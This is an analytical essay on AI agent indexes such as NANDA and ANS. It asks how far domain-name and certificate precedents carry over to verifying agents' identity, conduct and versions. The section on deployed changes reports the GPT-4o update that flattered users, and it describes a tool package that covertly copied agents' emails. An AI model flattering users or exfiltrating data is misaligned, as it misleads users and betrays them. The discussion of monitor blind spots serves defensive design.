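# Where domain-name and web-certificate precedents break down for an index of AI agents

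## How domain names and web certificates work, and what an agent index is

An agent index is a service that maps an AI agent's identifier to information about how to reach the agent and to claims about it by its operator or others. Some writers call it an agent registry. An agent here means software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling tools or other services, without a person approving each step. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change or stop it.

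Several groups are building such indexes, and most borrow from systems the web has used for decades. The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into network addresses. A nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), coordinates DNS. Certificate authorities (CAs) sign the certificates that let a browser check which site it has reached. A single visit to a website illustrates most of how these systems work.

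### A visit to a website

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the browser needs the matching numerical address, because internet traffic travels by numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, a server that an internet provider or a large public service runs to look up addresses for its users.

*DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) defines a domain name as an ordered list of labels. The order makes lookup possible. Read from the right, www.example.com starts with an unwritten root, followed by the top-level domain com, then example, then www. Whoever is responsible for one level can delegate the names beneath it to someone else, and the resolver follows these delegations down. It first queries a root server, which replies with the name servers for .com. It then queries a .com name server, which replies with the name servers for example.com. Finally, it queries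 an example.com name server, which returns the address of www.example.com, and the resolver passes that address to the browser.

The answer comes with a time to live (TTL), the period for which a resolver may reuse it before querying again. If the TTL is 3,600 seconds, the resolver can answer other requests for www.example.com from its stored copy for the next hour, without querying the servers for the root, .com or the site. This reuse is much of the reason the system can handle its load, which the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, puts at more than 100 million queries per second. But if the site moves to a new address during that hour, some visitors will still get the old one.

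The browser now has an address but has not verified that the machine there belongs to example.com. An attacker may have given the resolver a false address or be intercepting the connection. So the server presents a certificate, a signed file that binds a public key to a name, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks that the name is the one the user typed, that the certificate has not expired, and that it was signed by a CA the browser recognises.

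Before signing a certificate, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain name, a step called domain control validation. The CA gives the applicant a random token, the applicant publishes it in a DNS record under the name or at a set location on the website, and the CA looks for it there. Normally only someone who controls the name can do this, so passing the check is enough, and the CA doesn't need to find out who the applicant is. Software does all of this in seconds. Certificates also expire quickly. According to the security firm Encryption Consulting, their maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027. If something goes wrong before a certificate expires, the CA can revoke it, which means declaring that no one should rely on it any longer.

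### Who does what

The holder of a domain name, called the registrant, buys it from a registrar. The registrar passes the registration to the registry, which keeps the authoritative list of domain names with a given ending. Verisign is the registry for .com, according to *What is ICANN?* by the registrar Epik.

ICANN sits above the registries, but its role is more limited than its reputation suggests. It describes itself as a California-based nonprofit that helps coordinate the internet's unique identifiers, including the root zone, the list of top-level domains from which every lookup starts. It draws up contracts with registries and accredits registrars, but it does not run the system directly. Independent organisations operate the root servers, and every zone below the root has its own policies. *A Domain Insider's Guide to the Industry*, from Public Interest Registry, the organisation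 behind .org, calls ICANN's mission very narrow and technical, and adds that ICANN does not police the internet. Anyone who proposes an "ICANN for agents" therefore has to specify whether they mean coordinating a list of names, writing contracts, or policing, which ICANN does not do.

Browser and operating system makers hold the power over web certificates. Browsers trust a CA's signature only if their maker has put that CA on its list of trusted ones. The list and the rules for staying on it make up a root program. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), a site whose certificate comes from an unlisted CA can trigger a warning or an error page. Listed CAs must follow a common rulebook called the Baseline Requirements. CAs and browser makers write it by consensus in the CA/Browser Forum, and no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to it. But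 Google can remove a CA that breaks the rules, or take the milder step of rejecting only the certificates that the CA issues after a chosen date and accepting older ones until they expire. Mozilla runs a root program for its own software, and its *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* lists a revised policy in force since 1 July 2026.

The CAs, the certificates and the browser rules together make up the web's public key infrastructure, or web PKI. A relying party is whoever acts on a name or certificate. Usually it is a browser operated by a person, who can read the warning page and close the tab.

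### What changes when the visitor is an agent

Maria Gorskikh, a contributor to the index project NANDA, calls an agent a model that uses tools in a loop. In *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI*, Raskar and Gorskikh (2026) write that the model receives a goal, chooses an action, calls a tool, looks at the result and repeats until the task is done. Unlike a website, which waits for visitors, an agent can start the conversation itself. The other party may also be an agent, so there may be nobody to read a warning.

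*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that tells its payment agent to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The payment agent sees the invoicing agent's web address and valid certificate, and must decide whether that agent belongs to the supplier or is a convincing fake with a similar name.

An index is supposed to help with that decision, but builders disagree about how much it should store. The glossary in *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes an index that stores cryptographic identifiers, descriptions of abilities, trust information and audit logs. The NANDA project's own design, from the same year, stores little more than a pointer.

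### A lookup through NANDA

NANDA, short for Networked AI Agents in a Decentralized Architecture, is a project that began at MIT. It is based on the projection that the internet will hold trillions of agents that move between machines in milliseconds, too fast for the DNS. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by keeping anything that changes often out of the index.

Suppose a client wants to reach the agent named urn:agent:salesforce:starbucks, an example from the paper. The client sends that name to the index, which returns a small signed record containing the agent's identifier, one or more web addresses and a time-to-live (TTL), the period during which the client may store and reuse the record. One of the addresses leads to a longer document, the AgentFacts, which lists the agent's current endpoints (the addresses at which it accepts requests), its abilities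 and any certifications. Outside issuers can sign these claims, and the client checks their signatures before it picks an endpoint and connects. To avoid revealing its interest to the agent's operator, the client can fetch a copy of the AgentFacts from a third party's server. If it only needs to connect, it can skip the document and go straight to a routing service.

NANDA divides the work much as the DNS does. The index, like the .com registry, holds a short entry that seldom changes, while the AgentFacts, like the site's own name server, hold details that the operator can update at will. NANDA adds signed claims about the agent, which an ordinary address lookup doesn't provide.

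The design caps the index record at 120 bytes, which seems too small for the paper's own sample entry. An Ed25519 signature, the type the paper specifies, takes 64 bytes, and the first web address in the sample would take up the other 56, leaving no room for the identifier, the name or two further addresses. The cap is better read as a goal of keeping the index small than as a measured size.

A year later the project had a narrower aim. *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026) proposes an index for those who cannot easily publish agent information through a domain of their own. Its example is Moon Bakery, a small business that owns a domain but has a hosting company run its website. Another firm hosts the bakery's agent card, a machine-readable file in which an operator describes an agent's endpoints and abilities,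 and the agent runs on a cloud provider's machines. A client submits the identifier orders@moon-bakery.example to the index. The reply gives the location of the card, a link to a proof on the bakery's website that the bakery authorised the entry, and an address for checking whether anyone has revoked it. The client verifies all this before fetching the card and contacting the agent.

Under this draft, a client that already knows a working route through an organisation's own domain should use that route instead of the index. The project, which published its original design as *Beyond DNS*, now treats the DNS as the normal route and its index as the route for clients that don't know one. *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web*, a separate paper, keeps some of the larger ambition by having the index direct a client to one of many discovery systems. The July 2026 draft expressly excludes that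 function.

### A lookup through ANS

The Agent Name Service (ANS) takes the opposite approach. It is an open specification that ties an agent's identity to a domain name, certificates and a transparency log, which is a public append-only record that lets others detect whether an entry has been removed or altered. The April 2026 draft's lead author works at GoDaddy, a large registrar with an obvious interest in giving every agent a domain name. But the argument for building on the DNS does not depend on that interest, and companies in other businesses, such as Cloudflare and Salesforce, have also backed ANS.

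Most of the steps take place at registration. Courtney and colleagues use the example of a customer-support agent at support.example.com. Its operator applies to a Registration Authority, which performs domain control validation just as a CA would. The agent then has two certificates. The server certificate is an ordinary web certificate from a public CA. The identity certificate covers a longer name, ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com, which includes the software version. A private CA has to issue it, because the Baseline Requirements forbid public CAs from putting that kind of name in a server certificate. The browser root programs therefore have no control over the identity certificate, and whoever runs a client that uses it must choose to trust the private CA. The Registration Authority then enters the registration in the log, and the operator publishes a few DNS records.

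A client that knows the name support.example.com begins with a normal DNS query for a text record at _ans.support.example.com. The record, which in the worked example has a TTL of one hour, states which protocol the agent uses and where its agent card is. The client fetches the card and connects. How much it verifies is up to the client:

| Tier | What the client checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate, as a browser would |
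| Silver | The same, and that the certificate's fingerprint matches one that the operator has published in the DNS, with DNS signatures to protect it |
| Gold | All of the above, and that the registration appears in the transparency log |

The log check takes little data or computation. The log operator combines the entries pairwise into hashes (short digital fingerprints), then keeps combining those hashes pairwise until one root hash remains, which it signs. To confirm that an entry is in the log, a client needs only the entry and one hash for each level of this tree. For a log of *n* entries, that is about log₂ *n* hashes, so a billion entries require roughly 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

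A tier describes what a particular client did. Two clients can connect to the same agent at the same moment and get different levels of assurance, so "a Gold agent" has no meaning in this scheme.

ANS leaves search to independent services, which can read the published log events and build their own catalogues. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* already offers a searchable registry. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it intended to take on the project, and the specifications are still drafts. According to *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, on the project's site, ANS establishes identity, and applications still decide what another agent may do.

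### Other designs

Some designs are simpler. In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a client that knows an agent's domain fetches the agent card from a fixed path on that domain, without using an index. The MCP registry is a central catalogue of servers for the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the registry's publishers log in through GitHub and must add a DNS record if they want to publish under a domain's name. Several of the paper's authors also work on NANDA, one of the five designs it compares. *A Framework for Agent Discovery in DAWN* (Zhang, 2026), written for DAWN, an agent discovery effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force, sorts the growing number of proposals into extensions of DNS naming, files in which hosts describe themselves, and registry protocols.

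### When a precedent transfers

Supporters of ANS point out that the DNS has served the internet for forty years, and infer that agents should build on it. Raskar and colleagues draw on the history of dial-up instead. Telephone lines seemed the natural way to carry the early internet because they already reached most homes, and they worked until people wanted fast, always-on connections. Both accounts are true, but neither settles much, because a precedent from websites applies to agents only if the conditions that made it work also hold for agents.

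Domain control validation works because it checks a narrow claim, that the applicant controls the domain name, and the applicant can prove this by doing something only the controller can do.

The lesson still applies to a supplier that runs its invoicing agent under its own domain, because the supplier can publish the token.

Raskar and colleagues also describe a man with a personal agent and the address john@example.net. His email provider controls example.net, so a token in that domain's records would prove nothing about John. Proof is still needed, but it has to come from the individual account or from an identity service that can vouch for it.

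But the precedent misleads if the payment agent treats a successful check as a sign that the supplier's agent will bill the right amount. Publishing a token shows who controls a name today, and a supplier whose agent overcharges every customer could pass the same check.

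## Proof of who controls a name against proof of how an agent behaves

A certificate authority could vouch that someone controls a name, that the name's holder is a particular company, or that the company deals honestly. Each claim requires different checks. If a supplier that overcharges holds a valid certificate, whether that counts as a fault depends on which of these claims the authority should vouch for.

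An ordinary web certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain name, as MozillaWiki explains. An extended validation (EV) certificate also names the legal entity behind the site, with its business address, place of incorporation and registration number. Neither kind shows how the holder behaves. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), an EV certificate gives no assurance that its holder is actively doing business, obeys the law, deals honestly or is safe to do business with. A certificate authority can therefore investigate a dishonest company thoroughly and still issue it an EV certificate without breaking any rule.

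### NANDA's argument

In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar and colleagues object that a web certificate "says nothing about an agent's code or behaviour". Their case, spread over that paper and its companion *Upgrade or Switch*, comes to this:

1. A web certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain.
2. Anyone who deals with an agent needs to predict how it will act.
3. Control of a domain does not predict how an agent will act.
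4. So agents need behavioural attestation, meaning signed statements about how an agent acts or has acted, with the evidence.

In the companion paper, Raskar and colleagues expect regulators and other agents to demand tamper-evident logs of an agent's actions and proof of its code. Both would move with the agent when it changes hosts.

Extended Validation (EV) certificates verify an organization's legal identity as well as its control of a domain, so the claim that certificates prove only control is slightly too strong. This correction barely weakens the argument, because EV certificates don't cover conduct either. The harder questions are whether the need to predict conduct is new, and whether knowing who is behind an agent is a poor guide to how it will act.

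### Phishing sites hold valid certificates

Web users have always needed to know how a site's owner will behave, such as what the owner will do with a card number they type in, and a certificate never told them that. In 2025, 87% of the malicious activity that the security firm Zscaler blocked came over encrypted channels, according to its *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing Initial Access Report* (2026). The figure isn't limited to phishing, but it suggests how little an encrypted connection reveals about the other party's intentions.

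CAs argued over this a decade ago, when Let's Encrypt began to issue free, automated certificates. Aas (2015), the executive director of its parent organisation, argued in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that CAs were badly placed to police content. A CA has little ongoing view of a site, whereas Google and Microsoft crawl the web constantly. Site owners can change their content much faster than a CA can issue or revoke a certificate. The phishing may be on a single page, while the certificate covers the whole domain name. A strict CA also achieves little if a fraudster can go to a laxer one. Aas also worried that, once every site needs a certificate, a CA that wrongly refuses one would be censoring the site.

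Let's Encrypt nevertheless checked applicants against Google's Safe Browsing list, because many people were uneasy about CAs entirely giving up trying to stop phishing. It ended the checks in January 2019. Netcraft, a security firm, had pointed out that a fraudster probably gets the certificate before uploading the phishing page, so there is nothing to find when the check is made.

Some in the industry wanted CAs to do more. The SSL Store's open letter, *A Call To Let's Encrypt*, urged Let's Encrypt to stop issuing certificates for names containing "PayPal". It had issued more than 15,000 of them, and in TechTarget's *DV certificates abused, but policing may not be possible*, the SSL Store's analyst Vincent Lynch judged that over 99% of the sites were for phishing. The SSL Store sells certificates and was competing with a free rival, but that doesn't change the count. A CA could have refused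 names that contained a famous brand, but it would have had much more trouble protecting the many businesses too obscure to appear on a list of brands.

Browser makers, which can see the pages themselves, now do most of this work. Google's Safe Browsing and Microsoft's SmartScreen maintain lists of dangerous addresses, and a browser that uses one warns its user before opening a listed page. Phishing still continues on a large scale. The *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, put the number of attacks in the last quarter of 2025 at 853,244.

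The gap that Raskar and colleagues describe may be an old division of labour. If so, agents could use ordinary certificates for identity and something like Safe Browsing for conduct. That arrangement worked for websites because of two conditions that seem less likely to hold for agents.

Browser blocklists work partly because phishing pages are public, so Google's crawler can usually fetch what a victim would see. An agent that overcharges does so in a private exchange with one customer, and it might handle a crawler's test order correctly. Blocklists also depend on a handful of browsers that carry them to nearly everyone by default. Companies build agents from many different models and frameworks, with no common program in which to ship a list. One advantage of agents is that an operator can program them to refuse a blocklisted connection every time, whereas a person can click past a warning.

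Raskar and colleagues are right, then, that something is missing. But it may be the reporting and distribution that browser makers supplied, which a new kind of certificate wouldn't necessarily provide.

A signature also proves only who made a claim. The sample AgentFacts in *Beyond DNS* lists a Salesforce translation agent with a performance score of 4.8 and a certification level of "verified", issued by Salesforce itself. Raskar and colleagues do let clients require approved issuers or at least two independent audits, and a client about to send money probably should. That still leaves the question of what such audits could measure.

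### Certificates that do depend on conduct

CAs already deal with conduct when it comes to software, though Aas's reasoning might suggest that they never can. A publisher signs its programs with a code-signing certificate, so that an operating system can check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

Under the CA/Browser Forum's current code-signing rules, a CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours once it has reasonable assurance that someone used the certificate to sign "Suspect Code". The term covers malware, spyware and programs that install without consent or resist removal. It also covers code with serious vulnerabilities, so a careless but honest publisher can lose its certificate too. The CA must start investigating a report within 24 hours, and it gives more weight to reports from an anti-malware organisation or the police than to an anonymous complaint.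 If it concludes that the publisher signed the code intentionally, it must not issue that publisher another certificate. A publisher whose key was stolen can get a replacement, but after a second such theft it generally needs permission from the platform's maker.

The rules used to be looser. Participants in a CA/Browser Forum (2022) discussion described a process in which the CA first told the publisher about the malware. If the publisher replied within 72 hours, the CA could assess the impact before acting, and it had up to seven days to revoke. Five CAs and Microsoft voted for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-18* (2023), which tightened the requirements and gave CAs until April 2024 to comply.

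This precedent is relevant to NANDA's argument because it shows that a certificate can depend on conduct without anyone having to predict it. The CA identifies the publisher, issues the certificate, and revokes it if someone produces evidence of malware. An agent index could treat registrations the same way.

An index of AI agents that adopted the code-signing rule would inherit its serious limits. The rule takes effect only after someone has found the malware, often on a victim's machine. AppViewX's *Code Signing Certificates Drop to 460 Days in 2026* describes a case from late 2024 in which researchers at the security firm HarfangLab found criminals signing malware with legitimate certificates, which helped the malware get past security checks.

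Revoking a code-signing certificate can also block harmless programs, because the certificate identifies a publisher and not a particular program. Revocation can invalidate everything the publisher has signed with it. To limit the damage, the CA can choose the date from which the certificate counts as invalid, and software should still accept programs with a timestamp before that date. Some malware stays valid if the date is too late, but harmless programs stop working if it goes back to the day of issue, a worry that participants in the 2022 discussion raised about drivers. A platform's maker can also ask the CA to delay a revocation that would cause widespread disruption.

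The ban on deliberate offenders is also limited, because it applies only to the CA that concluded the publisher had offended deliberately. The publisher can try another CA, which may not know what the first one found. Participants in a CA/Browser Forum (2025) discussion suggested that transparency logs could expose abusive signers across CAs.

An agent's misconduct is also harder to reproduce than a malicious program's. A signed program is a fixed file, which an antivirus laboratory can copy, run and send to the CA for checking. An agent's conduct depends on its model, its instructions, its tools and the request it receives. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. A CA that tries to reproduce an overcharge may therefore receive a correct invoice. The incorrect invoice is still evidence, especially if the agent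 signed it. The code-signing precedent is most useful for harms that leave such a record, and of little use when the only evidence is one party's account of a conversation.

### When it is enough to know who pays

Among established businesses, knowing who controls an agent often does help predict how it will behave, contrary to another assumption in NANDA's argument. A company that orders from a large retailer relies on the retailer to refund it if the staff make a mistake, so it doesn't study the staff's character. The retailer trains its staff partly because it has to refund customers for their mistakes.

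The same could hold for agents. If a solvent company is responsible for whatever its agent does, the other party mainly needs to know which company that is, and can leave predicting the agent's behavior to the people who run it. The EV guidelines fit this reasoning. They exclude any assurance about conduct, but one of their stated purposes is to help law enforcement investigate a certificate's holder or take legal action against it.

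Suppose an agent's misconduct costs a customer $50,000, and the customer has a 90% chance of winning full compensation. Before legal costs, the customer's expected loss is $5,000. If the operator has only $10,000, the most the customer can recover is $10,000, and the expected loss rises to $41,000. If the customer can't find the operator at all, it loses the full $50,000. All three cases could involve the same agent and the same proof that someone controls its domain name.

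Liability fails most clearly when the operator is anonymous or has no money. A fraudster can stay anonymous, drop one domain and register another cheaply. An agent operator's solvency is also harder to judge than a shop's, because one faulty agent can repeat an error with thousands of customers before anyone notices. An operator that could easily pay one claim may be unable to pay them all. Insurance would help, and an index could record proof of it, which is easier to check than good behaviour.

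Some harms can't be undone. If an agent publishes a patient's medical records or deletes research data that nobody had backed up, a solvent operator can pay damages but can't restore the patient's privacy or the data. In such cases, the other party needs some evidence of how the agent behaves before dealing with it.

Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Ordinary contract and negligence law can already apply to a company that runs software, but there is still room for dispute over who pays when an agent goes beyond its instructions or passes work to another agent.

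NANDA's argument is therefore much stronger for some transactions than for others. An agent that orders office supplies from an established firm probably needs only proof of identity and a contract, but one that hands over medical records or deals with an operator nobody can trace needs more.

### Whether the internet already has the blueprint

The best-known recent case for using the existing infrastructure comes from Jared Sine, chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, published in *Fortune* in November 2026, Sine writes that the DNS let names such as Amazon.com become commercial identities people could trust. Sine argues that the DNS can readily do this for agents because it already does it for websites and email. Without a shared standard, Sine predicts, each company's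 agents will work best with that company's preferred merchants.

The warning about closed systems is a good one, whatever GoDaddy stands to gain, but the historical argument is less convincing. The DNS and certificates help a browser looking up amazon.com reach Amazon. They don't stop anyone from registering a similar name, as the thousands of "PayPal" certificates showed. Names were only part of why people trusted Amazon, and they would be only part of a system for agents modeled on that history. People also trusted Amazon because their parcels arrived, they could get refunds when one didn't, and browsers warned them about many of the fakes.

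Sine also imagines a supplier that buys a procurement agent other companies use to choose between suppliers. The new owner keeps the software and domain name the same but nudges the agent to recommend the supplier's products. Sine says ANS would let customers check who operates the agent and whether its ownership or software has changed. Learning about the sale would give customers a reason to look more closely, but they still wouldn't know whether the recommendations were biased, and the previous owner could have biased them too.

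### The $50,000 payment

Sine writes that ANS would help agents "distinguish legitimate services from convincing imposters before moving money". The ANS draft's example of a $50,000 payment to a supplier is a good test of this claim. In it, an attacker has registered a look-alike domain, payments-supplier.example.com, and obtained an ordinary certificate for it.

The attacker can also register with ANS. Courtney and colleagues deliberately require little for registration: a domain, a version number, at least one endpoint and a request for an identity certificate. An attacker who controls the look-alike domain can supply all of these, pass domain control validation and appear in the transparency log. A payment agent that runs every check up to the Gold tier will correctly confirm that it has reached the agent registered at the look-alike domain.

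To catch the fraud, the payment agent has to compare the name with something its company already knows. If the company has the supplier's real domain on record, the mismatch reveals the fraud, and an ordinary web certificate would have worked almost as well.

If they don't, the payment agent could compare the legal entity identifier (LEI) in an optional ANS field with the one in the supply contract. An LEI identifies an organisation whichever domain it uses. But LEIs are public, so an attacker can copy one into an application. The field is useful only if the Registration Authority has checked that the applicant is that organisation, and the draft provides for this check only "when applicable".

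Now suppose the supplier is genuine and its agent bills $50,000 for goods worth $30,000. Courtney and colleagues don't claim that their protocol would detect this. They divide the evidence about an agent into three layers, of which ANS itself supplies only foundational identity:

| Layer | Evidence | Who supplies it | How it bears on the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational identity | Domain control, certificates, log entry | The ANS Registration Authority | Shows which domain the agent belongs to |
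| Operational maturity | Security audits, compliance certificates, lists of software components | Outside auditors, usually yearly or quarterly | Shows that the supplier had certain controls when the auditor looked |
| Behavioural reputation | Transaction records, settlement rates, dispute flags | Scoring services, with updates in seconds | May show that other customers have disputed their bills |

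ANS also has monitors that compare an agent's live DNS records and metadata with its log entry. If several monitors report a mismatch and the Registration Authority confirms it, search services remove the agent from their results. The monitors don't detect an agent that overcharges if its DNS records and metadata still match the log.

In this case the customer's best protection is probably its contract. The customer knows who the supplier is and can demand the extra $20,000 back, whereas money sent to the look-alike would most likely be gone. Proof of identity therefore helps the customer recover a loss, even though it doesn't show whether the supplier will bill correctly.

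In the hardest case, an attacker takes over the real supplier's agent and changes the bank account on a genuine invoice. The domain and certificates are valid, the last audit may have been accurate, and the agent's reputation stays good until the first victim complains. Accounts departments already face a similar fraud by email, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or colleague and asks for a transfer. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* recorded a 136% rise in such wire-transfer attacks over the previous quarter. A careful clerk confirms new bank details by calling a number already on file. A payment agent can do much the same by holding any transfer to an unfamiliar account until someone at the supplier confirms it through a separate channel.

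## When an agent changes but its name does not

A supplier's agent can start sending wrong invoices even if no one has attacked it. The supplier may have rewritten the agent's instructions, or the model provider may have updated the AI model it runs on. The domain name, certificates and index entry stay the same, so a customer has no obvious reason to think anything has changed.

Whether the customer is still dealing with the same agent depends on what "same" means:

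- The name is the same if the identifier, such as support.example.com, still leads to the agent.
- The operator is the same if the same person or organisation can change or stop it.
- The software is the same if the code, model, instructions and settings are unchanged.
- The behaviour is the same if the agent would handle the same requests as before, allowing for the normal variation in a model's outputs.

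An agent's name, operator, software and behavior can easily vary separately. If a company sells support.example.com to a competitor, the name stays the same but the operator changes. An ordinary software release changes the software but not the name or operator. Two shops that rent the same agent from a vendor run identical software under two names. An agent that remembers past conversations can behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, even if nobody has changed its code.

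It is hard even to define what counts as the same software and behaviour. Glukhov's *Position*, a 2026 paper on model identity, argues that neither obvious method settles whether two models are the same. Comparing their behaviour is inconclusive because models that match on any finite set of tests may still differ on other requests. Comparing their internals doesn't work either, because models built differently can compute the same function. Glukhov accepts treating models as stable objects, but wants people to state which differences they are ignoring. An index that records versions also has to decide which differences to ignore.

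### What can change behind the name

| What changes | Example | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The operator moves to a cheaper model | Operator |
| Instructions | A new prompt tells the agent to offer fewer refunds | Operator |
| Tools | An email tool gains a new function in an update | The tool's developer |
| Memory | The agent stores a customer's false claim as a fact | The agent, from its conversations |
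| Retrieved content | A price list or web page the agent reads is out of date | Whoever maintains the document |
| The supplier's model service | The supplier updates a model but keeps its product name | Model supplier |

An operator that edits its agent's prompt knows about the change and can announce it. But it may never hear about an update to the model service, which another company runs. Some suppliers offer pinned model versions, which they promise not to change before retiring them. Pinning prevents most such surprises, but the operator still has to switch when the supplier retires the version.

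Memory and retrieved content are harder to version because they change during normal use. Customers would learn nothing useful from a new version number for every remembered conversation, but a single false entry in memory can matter more than a month of code changes.

### Changes in deployed systems

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. Automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test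 for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. The update would have reached a business whose agent used the latest ChatGPT version, but not one whose agent used a pinned version of the model. If OpenAI's tests missed the problem, the operator of a small support agent would probably have missed it too until customers complained.

An agent's behaviour can also change without retraining. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced a decline in the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025 to faults in the systems that ran them. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally made models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Such faults don't change a model's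 weights, the numbers that training produces, so a hash of the weights stored in an index would have stayed the same.

An earlier study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found a larger change in how accurately GPT-4 could tell whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about the same as random guessing on a balanced set of questions.

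The third case involves a tool, the package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had no part in making it. According to Koi Security, the firm that exposed the package, it worked properly for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the package's author controlled. Koi estimated that the package was downloaded about 1,500 times a week.

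If a company's agent installed that update automatically, the agent's model and instructions stayed the same, its domain remained valid, and its emails still reached the right people. A customer who checked the agent's identity would have learned nothing about the copies. The tool's version number had changed, but the tool was a component inside the agent that customers never saw.

### How ANS records a change

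In ANS, the version number in an agent's name is meant to make such changes visible. Courtney and colleagues require a new version number and a new registration for every change to an agent's software or capabilities. If support.example.com moves from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, its operator creates a new key pair and registers the agent again to get an identity certificate for ans://v1.1.0.support.example.com. The server certificate doesn't change, because it covers only the domain name. The new log entry links to the one for version 1.0.0, and both versions can remain active while customers switch.

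Doing this by hand for a one-line fix would be tedious, so the project provides software that does it with a single command. To go back to older code, an operator registers that code under a new number and revokes the faulty version. The log therefore keeps the whole sequence, including the mistake.

The ANS monitors can also check an optional signed file called a Trust Card, which contains the agent's usual card plus its ANS name and any outside certifications. At registration, the Registration Authority can hash the Trust Card's contents and store the hash in the log. A monitor later fetches the live card, hashes it and compares the result with the logged hash. Even a one-character edit gives a different hash, so the monitor can detect changes such as an added endpoint or a removed certification.

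A longer design document, *Agent Name Service*, says of the version number, "No mechanism binds the label to the running code." The operator supplies the number, and the Registration Authority records it. By contrast, GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* presents the identity certificate as a way for agents to tell trusted versions of code from compromised ones. That is true only if the operator registers each change honestly. An attacker who takes over the server and its keys can run new code with the old certificate.

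The design document asks operators to register again after a change to the code, model weights, prompt templates, safety settings, tool permissions, protocol schema or the version of the document collection that the agent searches. This list is sensible and close to the one above, but it leaves out memory. The document also assumes that the operator knows about every change. It acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce the rule or detect changes that don't affect the declared records.

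A customer may not know which declared version of an agent it has reached. An agent can present its identity certificate, which includes the version, when it calls another service, but when a customer calls the agent, the agent presents its server certificate, which doesn't include the version. The customer then looks up the version in the DNS and the log. If versions 1.0.0 and 1.1.0 are both active behind the same server certificate, that certificate's fingerprint can match both log entries.

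ANS deals better with a change of operator. The Registration Authority repeats the domain check at every renewal and version change. Monitors check the public registration data for a new registrant, and the Registration Authority looks for a second provider trying to register the same domain. If it detects a change of control, it must revoke the old registration, because scoring services can attach an agent's reputation to its domain and a buyer shouldn't inherit the seller's good record. Detection takes time, however, and a sale of the whole company could escape all of these checks. If the supplier in Sine's example bought the firm behind a procurement agent and left its domain registration and accounts alone, the records would look the same as before.

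### An audit that outlasts the model

Suppose an auditor examines support.example.com at version 1.0.0 on 15 January. The operator adds the audit to its Trust Card, with an expiry date a year later, as in Courtney and colleagues' sample card. The next day, the agent's model supplier updates the model under the same product name. The agent now promises refunds that the operator's policy doesn't allow.

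The operator hasn't heard about the update, so it doesn't register version 1.0.1. The monitor runs its usual checks:

| What the monitor examines | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DNS records | The ANS records exist and have valid signatures | Pass |
| Server certificate | Its fingerprint is the one in the log | Pass |
| Trust Card | Its hash is the one in the log | Pass |
| Interface descriptions | Their hashes are the ones in the Trust Card | Pass |

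The monitor has nothing to report. The sample Trust Card has no field for the model, so even a careful operator could leave the card unchanged. The card links to a list of software components that could name the model, but someone would have to update that list. The audit could stay on the card for almost a year after its findings stopped applying.

Many agents would get even less scrutiny. According to the design document, most registered agents don't host a Trust Card, so the monitor checks only their DNS records and server certificates. If an operator hosts a card but didn't submit its contents at registration, the monitor uses the first copy it successfully fetches as the baseline, including any changes made before then.

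The log could also mislead an investigator. The design document justifies versioned registration with the example of a supplier that passes an audit on Tuesday and updates its model on Wednesday, before transactions go wrong on Thursday. If each change has its own log entry, the investigator can tell which version was active. In the support agent's case, the log would show version 1.0.0 on all three days. The entry would accurately record what the operator declared, but an investigator who took it as a record of what was running would look for the fault in the wrong place.

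The scheme is more useful when the operator knows about a change and reports it. Customers can then ask whether the audit covered the new version, and after an incident they can tell which of their transactions came before the change and which came after. An operator that lies also leaves a signed record of the version it claimed to be running, which could help a customer in a dispute.

ANS proposes using reputation to encourage honest reporting. A separate scoring service would treat an agent that registers frequent small changes as well maintained. It would mark down an agent that goes a long time without a new version and then changes its behaviour, but only if other agents or monitors notice. An operator can also easily game the score by registering new version numbers without changing anything. Customers can't tell from a version number what changed, and a firm that receives a new one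 every week will probably stop asking for new audits.

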